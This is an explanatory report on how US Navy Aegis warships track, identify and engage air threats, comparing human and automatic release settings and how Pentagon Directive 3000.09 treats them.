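# Automatic and manual engagement on US Navy Aegis warships

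## How an Aegis ship tracks, identifies and fires

Aegis is the air-defense system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It connects a radar and computers to the ship's missiles, guns and jammers, so that one ship can find aircraft and missiles at long range, track many at once and shoot them down. The first ship to carry it, the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983. In *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons, Scharre (2018) counted more than eighty American warships with the system.

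A captain can set Aegis to human release, in which no weapon fires without a person's positive action, or to automatic release, in which the computer fires at anything that meets the rules the captain has activated. Crews usually use human release. Whether that is the right choice depends on how people and computers share the work between the first radar echo and the launch, because both mistakes and delays arise during that work.

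### Why the Navy wanted an automatic option

The Navy built Aegis to defend against a large number of Soviet anti-ship missiles arriving together. *Battle Group Operations* (Phillips, 1981), an article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that advises the Navy on its combat systems, describes the defense against one such missile. Launched from 100 nautical miles away and flying at three times the speed of sound, it arrives in about three minutes. In that time the crews or their computers have to establish a radar track, identify it, judge the threat, decide whether to engage and which ship should do it, pass the order, point a fire-control radar at the target, compute a trajectory, launch a missile, guide it, see whether it hit, and fire again if it missed. The three minutes also include the interceptor's flight. Phillips thought that in an attack by many missiles, a group of warships might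 have to run several dozen of these sequences at once.

Computers took over part of the sequence well before Aegis. Young (1992) recounts in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* that once ships began to steer anti-aircraft weapons by radar, the calculations needed to control radar and missile together were too much for manual control, so computers did them instead. The missile threat grew more severe in the late 1960s, and the Navy responded with Aegis, which could automate far more than these calculations. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, Aegis was the Navy's first system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air attack.

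Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* (2021) that Aegis could in theory have run fully autonomously from its first day, but that crews chose whether to use it that way, depending on how far they trusted it. A manufacturer has reasons to speak well of its automation, but the Navy's own officers also say that engineers supply the capability and each captain decides how much of it to switch on.

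### One contact, from echo to intercept

When something appears at the edge of the ship's radar coverage, the radar (a SPY-1 on most ships and the newer SPY-6 on the latest destroyers) detects it without an operator having to search for it. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) puts the radar's capacity at more than 100 targets. The radar can search, track and help guide missiles at the same time.

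A single radar echo gives little more than a position, so the computers combine successive echoes with reports from other sensors to build a track, the record of one object that the ship is following. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) defines a track as everything the combat system knows about the object: its position and velocity, its class (aircraft, cruise missile, debris), its exact type if known, and whether it is friend or foe. The computers also smooth the measurements to reduce noise. Heavier smoothing gives steadier predictions of where the object will be, but the predictions respond more slowly when the object turns. Most combat systems therefore smooth the same data heavily to predict an intercept point and lightly to point an illuminating radar.

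Ideally, each track corresponds to one physical object. When objects fly close together or the measurements are poor, the computer can assign an echo to the wrong track. From here on, the crew and the computers work from the track rather than the object itself, so a wrong height or label stays with the track until somebody corrects it.

The crew must then identify the object, and Aegis is less capable at this than its reputation suggests. Its radar measures where an object is and how it moves, but does not detect an aircraft's markings. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, US Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Persian Gulf, ordered an inquiry, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). In an endorsement to it, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff,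 wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment." The computer can, however, attach a provisional label by rule. One rule active on Vincennes marked an unidentified air track as "assumed enemy" if it was flying at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots within set limits of range and height. No airliner like the one Vincennes shot down flies that fast, so such a rule can help identify missiles and fast jets but not slower aircraft.

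In Bath's account, the system then evaluates the threat by comparing the track's identity, characteristics and movement with the rules in force, to distinguish a missile heading for a ship from an airliner or harmless debris. On most settings a person then decides whether to shoot, but on the automatic setting the system engages if the track matches the rules.

The choice of weapon depends on range, remaining stocks and what is likely to work. An Aegis ship uses the SM-2, a surface-to-air missile, to defend itself and nearby ships against aircraft and cruise missiles within the radar horizon. The Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that can search, track and fire by itself. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, another Navy training text, describes it as the final defense against cruise missiles that have got past all other defenses. The ship can use jammers and decoys alongside both weapons. Operators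 can choose the weapon for each target, or software can recommend or assign one.

The reason for having several layers is partly arithmetical. Bath gives a simplified formula for the chance of destroying every missile in a raid:

P = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]ᵐ

Here p is the chance that one layer of defense destroys one attacker, n is the number of layers and m is the number of attackers. With five attackers and an illustrative p of 0.7, one layer stops the whole raid about 17% of the time, two layers about 62%, and three layers about 87%. The formula assumes that each layer succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is more plausible when the layers use different technology. It can also be used to roughly estimate the effect of delay. If a crew deliberates until the attackers have passed through the outer layer, only two of the three layers remain, and in this example the chance of stopping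 the whole raid falls from 87% to 62%.

To launch a missile, the combat system gives it a common clock and coordinate frame and ignites its motor. The system then sends most types of missile target data or steering commands by radio during flight. Some missiles home on radar energy reflected from the target, so the ship has to point an illuminator at the target in the last part of their flight. A cruiser has four illuminators and a destroyer three, so the computers have to schedule which missiles use them and when. Afterwards the crew and the system assess whether the target was destroyed, which would save the ammunition of the inner defensive layers, or whether they have to engage it again with less time.

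On every setting, the radar and computers do the routine tracking, calculate intercepts and steer the missile. The captain can have people identify contacts, decide whether to engage, choose the weapon and give the order to fire, or can leave some or all of these tasks to rules written in advance.

### How IFF and datalinks help to name a track

The quickest way to find out who an aircraft belongs to is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a cooperating aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Its modes include Mode II, which is military; Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use; and Mode IV, an encrypted military mode that an enemy should not be able to imitate. When Vincennes trained against American aircraft off the Philippines in May 1988, with ordinary air traffic nearby, the crew relied mainly on Mode IV to tell friend from attacker.

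IFF is much better at confirming friends than at identifying enemies. An aircraft that does not reply may be hostile, or its transponder may be broken or switched off. A civil code does not prove that an aircraft is civil, either. Fogarty found that Iranian military aircraft had used Modes I, II and III and had at times followed commercial air routes, and that airliners crossing the Gulf had changed their codes in flight. An operator can also attach a genuine reply to the wrong aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that this happened on Vincennes. An anti-ship missile has no transponder, so the crew has to judge it by its speed, height, course and any radar signals it emits.

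Datalinks are radio networks over which ships and aircraft exchange information about what they detect. Link 11 and the newer Link 16 carry tracks. The Cooperative Engagement Capability also shares the underlying radar measurements, so that several ships can build one track. A crew may learn through these networks that a contact on its radar is a jet that took off from its own carrier ten minutes ago. But the networks also introduce errors. Bath lists time delays, biases and dropouts, as well as units of different ages with different rules for numbering and identifying tracks. Ideally, every unit would hold the same object under the same number, in the same place and with the same identity. The Navy has worked on this for decades and has not finished. In March 2025 the cruiser USS Chosin ran tracking exercises, some of them with the destroyer USS Mustin over the Cooperative Engagement Capability,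 and DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, records performance problems in both that network and Aegis.

### Who sits in the combat information center

The crew fights from the combat information center, a darkened room of consoles and large screens. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training center when Scharre visited it, said the watch there has only ten or twelve people, who may have to direct fighters, fight off patrol boats and launch a helicopter while missiles come in from several directions.

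An identification supervisor operates the IFF equipment and assigns identities to tracks. A tactical information coordinator maintains the track picture that the ship shares with other units. A missile system supervisor handles missile engagements, and an anti-air warfare coordinator compiles the air picture and advises the officers in charge. They pass much of this information by voice over internal circuits. On Vincennes in 1988, the large screens showed the captain a track's identity, course and speed, but not changes in its altitude, which someone had to read from a small display on an individual console.

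The tactical action officer runs the room and is senior to these specialists, but ranks below the captain. The standing orders on Vincennes gave only these two officers the authority to release weapons. Activating a rule that lets the computer take part in firing requires separate authority. Scharre writes that the captain holds this authority and can delegate it to the tactical action officer only in written orders. The captain therefore decides both whether to shoot at a current track and, perhaps hours earlier, what the computer may do about tracks that nobody has seen yet.

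### Doctrine statements, and the person in or on the loop

The Navy calls such a rule a doctrine statement. In Aegis, "doctrine" means an instruction loaded into Command and Decision, the computer that applies the ship's rules to what the radar detects, rather than the usual military sense of teaching about how to fight. Each statement specifies an action to take if a track meets set limits of range, height, speed and identity.

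Many of these actions are harmless. One statement on Vincennes had the computer query radar tracks by IFF once a minute, and another alerted an operator to any inbound air track between 15 and 30 miles away. Weapons statements use the same logic, but their results are graver. They let a captain choose how much the computer does, which ranges from preparing part of the firing solution for a human to approve to firing unless a human stops it, a setting called Auto-Special. With no weapons statement active, the ship is on manual and people carry out each step.

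Writers on autonomous weapons say a person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until that person approves, and "on the loop" if the weapon will fire without approval but the person is watching and may stop it. If the person does nothing, whether through doubt, distraction or lack of time, the weapon will still fire when the person is on the loop but not when they are in it.

Practitioners don't always distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop". Calabrese, talking to The War Zone, described an operator "in the loop" who knows what the system is doing and can cancel it, an arrangement the Navy calls command by negation. By the definitions above, that operator is on the loop. Having a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee an independent check. A captain who approves a shot has usually not seen the target and relies on the same track, label and spoken reports as everyone else in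 the room.

### What is secret and what is public

The doctrine statements that ships load are classified. The released version of Fogarty's inquiry quotes several from 1988, but a censor blacked out some of the range and height limits and the whole opening paragraph on the ship's combat doctrine. The Navy let Scharre watch a simulated engagement but not record the exact wording of the commands. Findings on how well the system works against its targets are mostly secret too. DOT&E assessed the effectiveness of a recent software version in a classified March 2025 report.

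More sources remain than one might expect. Navy fact sheets and training texts, along with engineering articles from the Johns Hopkins laboratory, explain the sequence well but describe how the system ought to work. Officers and contractors give interviews, but tend to favor their own side of the story. Accident investigations give the most detail, down to the second and the button pressed, but cover only days when something went badly wrong. Public test reports are useful on reliability and equipment problems that affect every setting. DOT&E judged the same software version unsuitable for operations because of low reliability and availability. It also found continuing hardware and software problems in both the Aegis displays and the SPY-1 radar, which the crew needs to see a track.

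## The four engagement settings, as demonstrated to an outside observer

Scharre's *Army of None* gives the fullest public account of how a crew switches between manual and automatic firing. Scharre, who had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted US policy on autonomy in weapons, went to Dahlgren, Virginia, where the Navy trains its Aegis crews, to see whether Aegis could be a model for using autonomous weapons safely. Captain Galluch explained the settings and how ships write their doctrine statements, then had sailors fire simulated missiles on each setting.

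### What the computer does on each setting

The settings differ in what happens once a track looks worth shooting at.

In the manual setting, people carry out each step of the engagement. They pick the track, work through the firing solution (the preparation that will bring an interceptor to the target) at their consoles, and tell one another as they complete each part. An officer then gives the order to fire, and a sailor presses a button. If nobody takes the next step, the engagement stops and no missile is fired.

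Semi-Auto requires an active doctrine statement. When a track meets the statement's conditions, Command and Decision automatically generates part of the firing solution. The crew completes the rest and decides whether to fire, and the ship does not fire if nobody acts.

Auto SM automates more of the preparation for firing than Semi-Auto does. SM stands for Standard Missile, the family that includes the SM-2. Despite its name, Auto SM is human release, like manual and Semi-Auto, because the ship does not fire unless a person takes a positive action. Scharre does not list the additional steps that the computer takes over in Auto SM, so an outsider can know that the crew has less left to do than in Semi-Auto, but not exactly what.

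Auto-Special is the only setting with automatic release. Command and Decision prepares the engagement and fires at any track that meets the statement's conditions, unless the crew monitoring it intervenes. A hardware switch, described below, must also allow the missile to fire.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, distinguishes human from automatic release by the order of target selection and weapon activation. A person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target and then activates the weapon, while an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it.

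Each weapons statement has its own setting, so it is slightly misleading to describe a whole ship as "on" one of them. In Scharre's example, a ship uses Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may give less warning. Galluch said a captain can bring up all the statements with one push of a button, or some of them, or one at a time. Whether a ship would have fired by itself therefore depends on the kind of track.

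No second public source appears to describe the same four settings. Singer's *In the Loop?* (2009) also lists four modes, but they are Semi-Automatic, Automatic Special, Automatic and Casualty, with no Manual. In Singer's account, people using Automatic Special set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In Casualty, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. Singer gives no source for the list or the descriptions. Scharre's list deserves more weight because it comes from the officer in charge of training Aegis crews, and Scharre watched a crew use every setting. The two lists could conceivably describe different generations of software, but neither author suggests this.

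Other Navy material agrees with Scharre on the general mechanism but doesn't name the settings. According to *Fire Control Systems*, operators use doctrine statements to control three separate programs: Command and Decision, weapons control and the radar. A Navy specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires technical manuals to cover how crews insert doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions. Commander Christi Montgomery, who interviewed Aegis operators for the Naval War College paper *Trust in the Machine* (2019), comes closest to confirming the most important distinction. Montgomery writes that Aegis can go from detection to launch without human intervention, but that the Navy deliberately breaks the sequence for human intervention before the engagement. Montgomery relies on Scharre for some points, so the two accounts are only partly independent.

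### From the review board to the firing key

The ship's doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, drafts the doctrine statements. Galluch said the board starts months before a deployment. It considers the ship's expected missions, the intelligence assessments and the region, and then recommends a set of statements to the captain.

Each statement is an if-then rule. Montgomery, drawing on a 1987 article by John Gersh, gives the kinds of condition that a crew can put in the "if" part:

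- where the track is, such as its range, bearing and height;
- how it is moving, including its course, its speed, whether it is approaching, and how close it will pass;
- the identity that the track carries;
- its response to IFF;
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater.

A weapons statement treats the identity, which may be wrong, in the same way as the ship's measurements of range and speed.

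Crews write some statements for threats in general and others for particular weapons they expect to face. They also use statements to concentrate the radar on certain sectors. A destroyer in the western Pacific might carry different statements from one in the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles behave differently. Montgomery adds that a crew should update its statements when the ship moves to another region. Army crews operating the Patriot air-defense system in Iraq in 2003 had no comparable freedom, because other people had written their rules years earlier.

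The captain then approves the statements. Deciding in advance gives the captain time to think about the rule and argue over it with the people who will use it. But the captain has to decide about a kind of track without knowing anything about the particular aircraft or missile that will later match the rule.

Crews usually group their statements into a non-saturation package, for when they have time to evaluate each threat, and a saturation package, for attacks with more incoming weapons than the operators can handle. Auto-Special belongs in the saturation package. Galluch called a saturation attack a "kill or be killed" scenario and described grouping the statements so that a single button activates all of them. Work likewise writes that Aegis has an automatic mode for raids that would overwhelm human operators.

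When many statements are active together, a low, fast aircraft might meet the conditions of two with different settings, and the crew needs to know beforehand what the computer will then do. Galluch said crews test how the statements overlap and what their combined effect will be. Montgomery reports that some operators still lacked trust in Aegis, partly because they did not understand how the statements interact in its logic. Montgomery names only one of the officers interviewed, a former air-defense instructor who had also served as combat systems officer on a destroyer, so it is hard to know how common the complaint is. The two accounts are compatible, because a crew can test a package against the situations it has thought of and still be unsure about the rest.

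When the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew first tests the weapons statements to find out whether anything in the local environment would cause the ship to fire in peacetime. The Fire Inhibit Switch makes this test safe. A sailor inserts a key and a red light comes on. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green, and only then can the weapons fire. When the light is red or the key is removed, the circuit carries no voltage that could ignite a missile's motor, even if the software has issued a firing command. Scharre writes that the switch governs all the ship's weapons, while Montgomery describes it more narrowly as enabling and disabling the vertical missile launchers.

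The crew can therefore activate the wartime rules with the switch on red while ordinary traffic passes. If Command and Decision tries to engage a scheduled flight, the crew learns, without harming anyone, that a statement is too broad. The test is much less useful for finding statements that are too narrow, because enemy missiles are unlikely to appear during it. It also covers only the traffic present at the time. An airliner that comes through a week later at an unusual height, or with the wrong label, may match a statement that nothing matched during the test.

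Navy teaching slides, at least one of which dates from 1994 or later, show that physical barriers of this kind also exist outside Aegis. *Weapon Posture 1* describes a state of readiness in which the crew has installed the firing devices and the commander may allow the fire control system to track and engage automatically. But according to the slide's notes, no weapon can fire from that posture until operators take further action, so a ship can have its automatic engagement software running while its weapons are unable to fire.

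Only the captain, or a tactical action officer with written authority, may then activate a weapons statement. *Battle Orders*, a slide from the Navy's course for surface warfare officers, tells future captains to state in their written battle orders how much latitude the tactical action officer will have in releasing weapons. It also recommends agreed engagement criteria and planned responses for a ship that has to go quickly from a peaceful environment into combat. Delegation can leave the decision to someone with much less experience than the captain. When Galluch took command of the destroyer USS Ramage, he had eighteen years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships. A written order at least requires the captain to decide how much authority to delegate before an attack.

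Activation takes seconds if the crew has already built and tested the statements. The public accounts give less detail about switching them off. Work writes that Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace, but he does not give the procedure. A crew member can prevent the next launch without using the software by turning the key back to red.

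### The demonstration and its timings

Galluch played the ship's commanding officer. Sailors qualified on Aegis sat at the same terminals and did the same jobs as they would at sea.

The team first put a simulated track on the screen, and Galluch ordered a manual engagement. Three sailors worked through the firing solution, each reporting when a step was complete. Galluch told the tactical action officer to turn the key to green and then gave the order to fire. A sailor pressed the button and called out that the missile was away. The whole process took well under a minute by Scharre's watch.

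The tactical action officer had turned the key back to red right after the launch. Galluch ordered the crew to activate a Semi-Auto statement, and the team brought up another track. This time Command and Decision generated part of the firing solution, and the time to fire fell by more than half, which puts it below thirty seconds. The crew repeated the routine with Auto SM, keeping the key on red while they activated the statement and turning it to green for the shot. Scharre doesn't give the time to fire for Auto SM.

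The Auto-Special demonstration began with the key in the switch and still on red, so the statement was active but the weapons could not fire. Scharre had expected the sailors to sit back and observe, but when a simulated threat appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned to green. Within what Scharre calls a handful of heartbeats (five take four or five seconds at a resting pulse), a sailor announced that missiles were away. The tactical action officer then turned the key back to red.

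In the final run, the crew again let Command and Decision fire on Auto-Special, but Galluch ordered them to abort the missile in flight. They pressed a button, and a few seconds later the missile disappeared from the radar, destroyed before it reached its target. A person supervising an automatic engagement can therefore still correct a mistake after launch if the target is far enough away and they notice it in time.

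These timings show the order of the settings, but they are poor estimates of how fast a crew would fire in battle. They come from a prepared crew using a simulator for a visitor. The sailors faced one target at a time, and they knew it was coming and which setting to use. Galluch's order to target the track also spared them most of the work of identifying it, which in a real engagement could take longer than everything that followed.

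The fastest and slowest times also cover slightly different events. The manual time runs from the appearance of a target through the crew's preparation to the launch. The Auto-Special time, a matter of heartbeats, starts only after the threat was on the screen and Galluch had ordered the key turned. Some of the gap therefore comes from when Scharre started counting. Most of it is probably real, since the sailors had no firing solution to work through on Auto-Special, but the demonstration cannot show exactly how much time was saved.

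The position of the key also affected how automatic the Auto-Special shot was. The computer prepared the engagement and launched the missile without anyone pressing the fire button, but only after the tactical action officer, with the track already on the screen, turned the key. In practice, a person had approved the shot. If the key had already been on green, the same statement would have fired without further human action. The crew would presumably have to leave it there during a saturation attack, since turning it separately for each missile would lose much of Auto-Special's speed. Whether a person must act before an Aegis ship fires therefore depends on both which statements are active and where the key is.

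Galluch told Scharre that the aim on every setting is "a conscious decision to fire a weapon." That description easily fits a captain who approves a particular shot. On Auto-Special with the key on green, the conscious decision is to activate the rule, which covers every track that meets the conditions, including any that the captain would have chosen not to fire on.

### An invented example: two statements and four tracks

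A simplified example can show how weapons statements work. Both of the following statements, and all their numbers, are invented.

- Statement A, for aircraft, on Auto SM: IF an air track has the identity "hostile", is above 1,000 feet, is flying at 80 to 900 knots, and is approaching within 40 nautical miles, THEN prepare a missile and wait for a person to fire.
- Statement B, for cruise missiles, on Auto-Special: IF an air track has the identity "hostile" or "unknown", is below 1,000 feet, is flying faster than 450 knots, and is approaching within 15 nautical miles, THEN fire.

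Statement B accepts unknown tracks because a sea-skimming missile appears late. At 550 knots it covers 15 nautical miles in about 98 seconds, and the captain who wrote this rule did not want to lose that time waiting for someone to change the track's label. Four objects now approach the ship, with both statements active and the key on green.

| Object | With the correct identity | With another identity |
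|---|---|---|
| Airliner at 12,000 feet and 380 knots, 20 nautical miles away | Neutral: neither statement applies | Hostile: A prepares a missile and waits |
| Friendly jet with a failed IFF, at 800 feet and 480 knots, 12 nautical miles away | Friend: neither statement applies | Unknown: B fires |
| Enemy attack drone at 3,000 feet and 100 knots, 20 nautical miles away | Hostile: A prepares a missile and waits | Unknown: neither statement applies |
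| Sea-skimming missile at 30 feet and 550 knots, 12 nautical miles away | Hostile: B fires | Friend: neither statement applies |

Height, speed and range are the same across each row. Only the identity changes, and in every row the result changes with it.

The friendly jet is the worst case. It is returning low and fast, and its transponder does not answer, so it looks like an unknown track. It is safe if someone in the combat information center has matched it to a jet that the carrier reported over the datalink and labeled it a friend. Otherwise, the computer correctly follows statement B, and the ship fires on the jet without anyone deciding to.

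The captain could narrow statement B to only hostile tracks. That would protect the jet, but the ship would then not fire automatically at a missile still labeled "unknown". A further statement could relabel any low, fast, approaching track as hostile, which would let the ship fire automatically at the missile but put the jet back in danger. The captain could also exclude the lane along which friendly aircraft return, because statements can include bearings and coordinates. That would protect the jet as long as it stayed in its lane, but the ship would not fire automatically at a missile in that lane. Each of these changes shifts the risk, whereas better information about the jet would reduce it. That information has to come from the crew, the datalinks or a working transponder.

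The airliner is in less danger because it is high and slow enough to fall under statement A. If somebody has wrongly labeled it hostile, the computer prepares a missile but does not fire it, so a person has a chance to catch the mistake. An operator who recalls that a flight is due, or asks why an attacker would be climbing, may refuse to fire. But one who looks only at the display will see a hostile track with a missile ready for it, and may well take this as confirmation that the aircraft is hostile.

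The drone is too slow to trigger statement B under any label, and it triggers statement A only once someone labels it hostile. Until then, the crew has to notice it flying toward the ship and deal with it by hand. A captain could write a statement for slow drones, but helicopters and light aircraft can also be slow, so it would need even more reliable identities than the other statements.

### Why Galluch sailed with no weapons doctrine active

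Galluch, who had deployed to the Persian Gulf several times, told Scharre he was comfortable sailing for months with no active doctrine. In his view, a captain activates weapons statements only when expecting a fight. This need not apply to statements that only query tracks or raise alerts, since they don't fire weapons.

His first reason was that a trained crew can launch a missile by hand in well under a minute, which he thought was fast enough for one or two threats. Activating a package that the crew has already built and tested also takes only seconds, so a captain loses little by leaving it off in quiet waters, provided some warning comes. Galluch described commanding officers as constantly weighing their readiness to fire against the chance of an inadvertent launch. If a statement were active for months, many thousands of harmless tracks might be checked against its conditions, and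 one wrong label could be enough to cause such a launch. The Navy's fear of repeating the Vincennes disaster of 1988 adds to this caution.

The operators Montgomery interviewed gave reasons of a different kind. They regarded the decision to use lethal force as a responsibility of command that should rest with a human, properly the commanding officer. They also worried about how statements interact and about the radar itself, which can report objects that do not exist or miss ones that do because of turbulent air and coastal clutter. The error rate is classified. The objection about command would hold even if the radar were perfect, but better equipment and testing could in principle resolve the doubts about reliability.

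Galluch nevertheless insisted on having the statements set up, tested and ready. He was concerned more with how much the ten or twelve people on watch can attend to before they miss something than with how fast a sailor can press a button. Engaging several missiles manually could also take too long. If a crew needed forty seconds for each shot and took its targets one after another, six missiles would take four minutes, and the supersonic missile in Phillips's example arrives in about three. Real crews can overlap some of the work, so this overstates the delay, but they also have to identify the targets and may have to fire at some twice.

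Galluch's approach depends on recognizing a large attack early enough to press the button and turn the key. Montgomery doubts that crews can count on this as supersonic anti-ship missiles spread, and gives the example of a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea. Its crew is on a peacetime mission, with the switch off and a human's permission required for every shot, and fires its interceptors too late. The story can't establish how often this would happen, but it illustrates how keeping the statements ready but inactive would fail if an attack began before the crew knew it was in a fight.

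## What Pentagon policy allows: Directive 3000.09 and automatic ship defense

Galluch left the weapons statements off until he expected a fight, and Aegis crews usually keep a person's approval in the firing sequence. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires neither practice. It permits a crewed warship to defend itself automatically, and it exempts weapons meant for that purpose from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons need. Keeping human approval on Aegis is therefore mainly the Navy's choice. A regional commander could still require it through rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may fire. Those rules are largely classified, so outsiders cannot tell how often a captain is free to choose.

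According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. The latest publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) reviewed it clause by clause and marked the changes since 2012.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

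The directive's central rule requires developers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The 2023 revision kept this wording, and Scharre notes that the phrase has been the centerpiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

The phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Its vagueness lets one policy cover both a single homing missile and a whole warship, but it also lets both defenders and critics of Auto-Special cite the phrase in their favor. The rule mentions commanders as well as operators, so the required judgment could be one that a captain made hours before the target appeared.

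Other requirements can be roughly compared with Aegis. The display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and crews need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The red and green lights of the Fire Inhibit Switch are a simple way of meeting part of this. A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request operator input. Aegis doctrine statements can limit range and position, but no public source mentions an expiry time, so the time limit presumably depends on someone remembering to switch the statement off.

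The directive allows some risk of unintended engagements. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing.

### Which of the four settings are autonomous

The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, said "human operator", but the change has no effect because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but its design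 lets operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur."

Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM are all semi-autonomous. Manual qualifies, even though people carry out each step, because the ship still fires a guided missile at the target they chose. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives today's precision-guided weapons as the typical semi-autonomous case.

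Semi-Auto and Auto SM fit the definition because it allows a computer to find, track and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, prioritize selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. In Auto SM, that control can be limited. The computer has already matched the track to a rule and prepared a missile, and the operator's "selection" may consist of approving what the computer has proposed.

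Auto-Special is an operator-supervised autonomous setting. It is not semi-autonomous, because under the directive's 2023 text the captain does not select targets by approving the doctrine statement. The text defines a specific target group as a discrete one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and excludes general classes of targets. "Any unknown track that is low, fast and approaching" is a general class, so activating such a rule does not select a target, though the captain may have exercised judgment over the use of force.

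Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, but a system loses this exemption if even one of its modes is meant to work autonomously. Scharre names Aegis and Patriot as examples of systems with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Aegis therefore needs the separate exemption for ship defense to avoid the review, even if crews mostly use it with human release.

### The exemption for crewed ships

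Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. They must verify that people can exercise judgment over the weapon, that its design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have examined it. Before fielding, they also look at test results, training and whether operators can understand the controls.

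Paragraph 1.2.d.(2) exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons from this requirement if they are "used to select and engage materiel targets for local defense" and their purpose is "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption applies to installations with people in them and to "onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel", such as warships.

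Auto-Special in a saturation package fits this description closely. "Time-critical" could also cover a single sea-skimming missile that leaves the crew too little time to respond. "Local defense" is harder to apply because the glossary doesn't define it, and an Aegis ship can use its missiles to protect nearby ships as well as itself.

"Materiel" means equipment as opposed to people. The 2012 version instead excluded "selecting humans as targets", and Scharre considers the substance unchanged. The restriction keeps such weapons from targeting individual people. But an aircraft is equipment even with a pilot or passengers aboard, so the restriction does not protect the friendly jet in the invented example, which was labeled "unknown" because its transponder failed.

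Horowitz says the exemption exists because automatic defenses for ships and bases have been around for decades and the ordinary review processes are enough to make sure they are safe. The original directive also required people to be in the same place as the weapon they were supervising, where they could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version relaxed this requirement, so the Pentagon can now put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without senior review. Scharre notes that the clause allowing this omits the conditions about local defense and time-critical or saturation attacks.

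Exempt weapons still go through testing and the normal purchasing approvals. Someone must also document why the exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding. An upgrade to an Aegis ship's software doesn't need senior review either, if its intended use stays within the exemption. These rules cover how the Pentagon approves weapons. They do not appear to prohibit a captain from activating Auto-Special against a lone aircraft in quiet waters, although the directive separately requires anyone using the weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

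The Pentagon has not published a decision that places Aegis under the exemption. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. This report bases its classification on the directive's text and on comments from people who worked on it.

### Horowitz on the missing "human in the loop"

Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. In the May 2025 article, Horowitz sought to correct three beliefs about it: that it bans some autonomous weapons, that it restricts research and prototypes, and that it requires a human in the loop. The drafters deliberately left the words "in the loop" out of the text. According to Horowitz, the directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, by someone accountable for it.

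Horowitz uses the Phalanx gun as an example. A person normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when there are too many incoming threats for a person to follow. A commander has authorized the gun's use to protect the ship, and an operator has decided to switch it to automatic. Horowitz counts both decisions as human judgment, although neither person chooses the target that the gun then shoots at. The same reasoning would cover Auto-Special. Horowitz would drop the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop because they suggest that a person continuously oversees each weapon, which isn't true even of ordinary guided missiles in flight.

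Pentagon officials still use the phrase "in the loop." In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published after President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities. This misreads the directive, though it may be a loose description of the chain of command, in which someone always authorizes the use of force. By contrast, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, explicitly commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on using nuclear weapons.

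### The revision ordered in 2026

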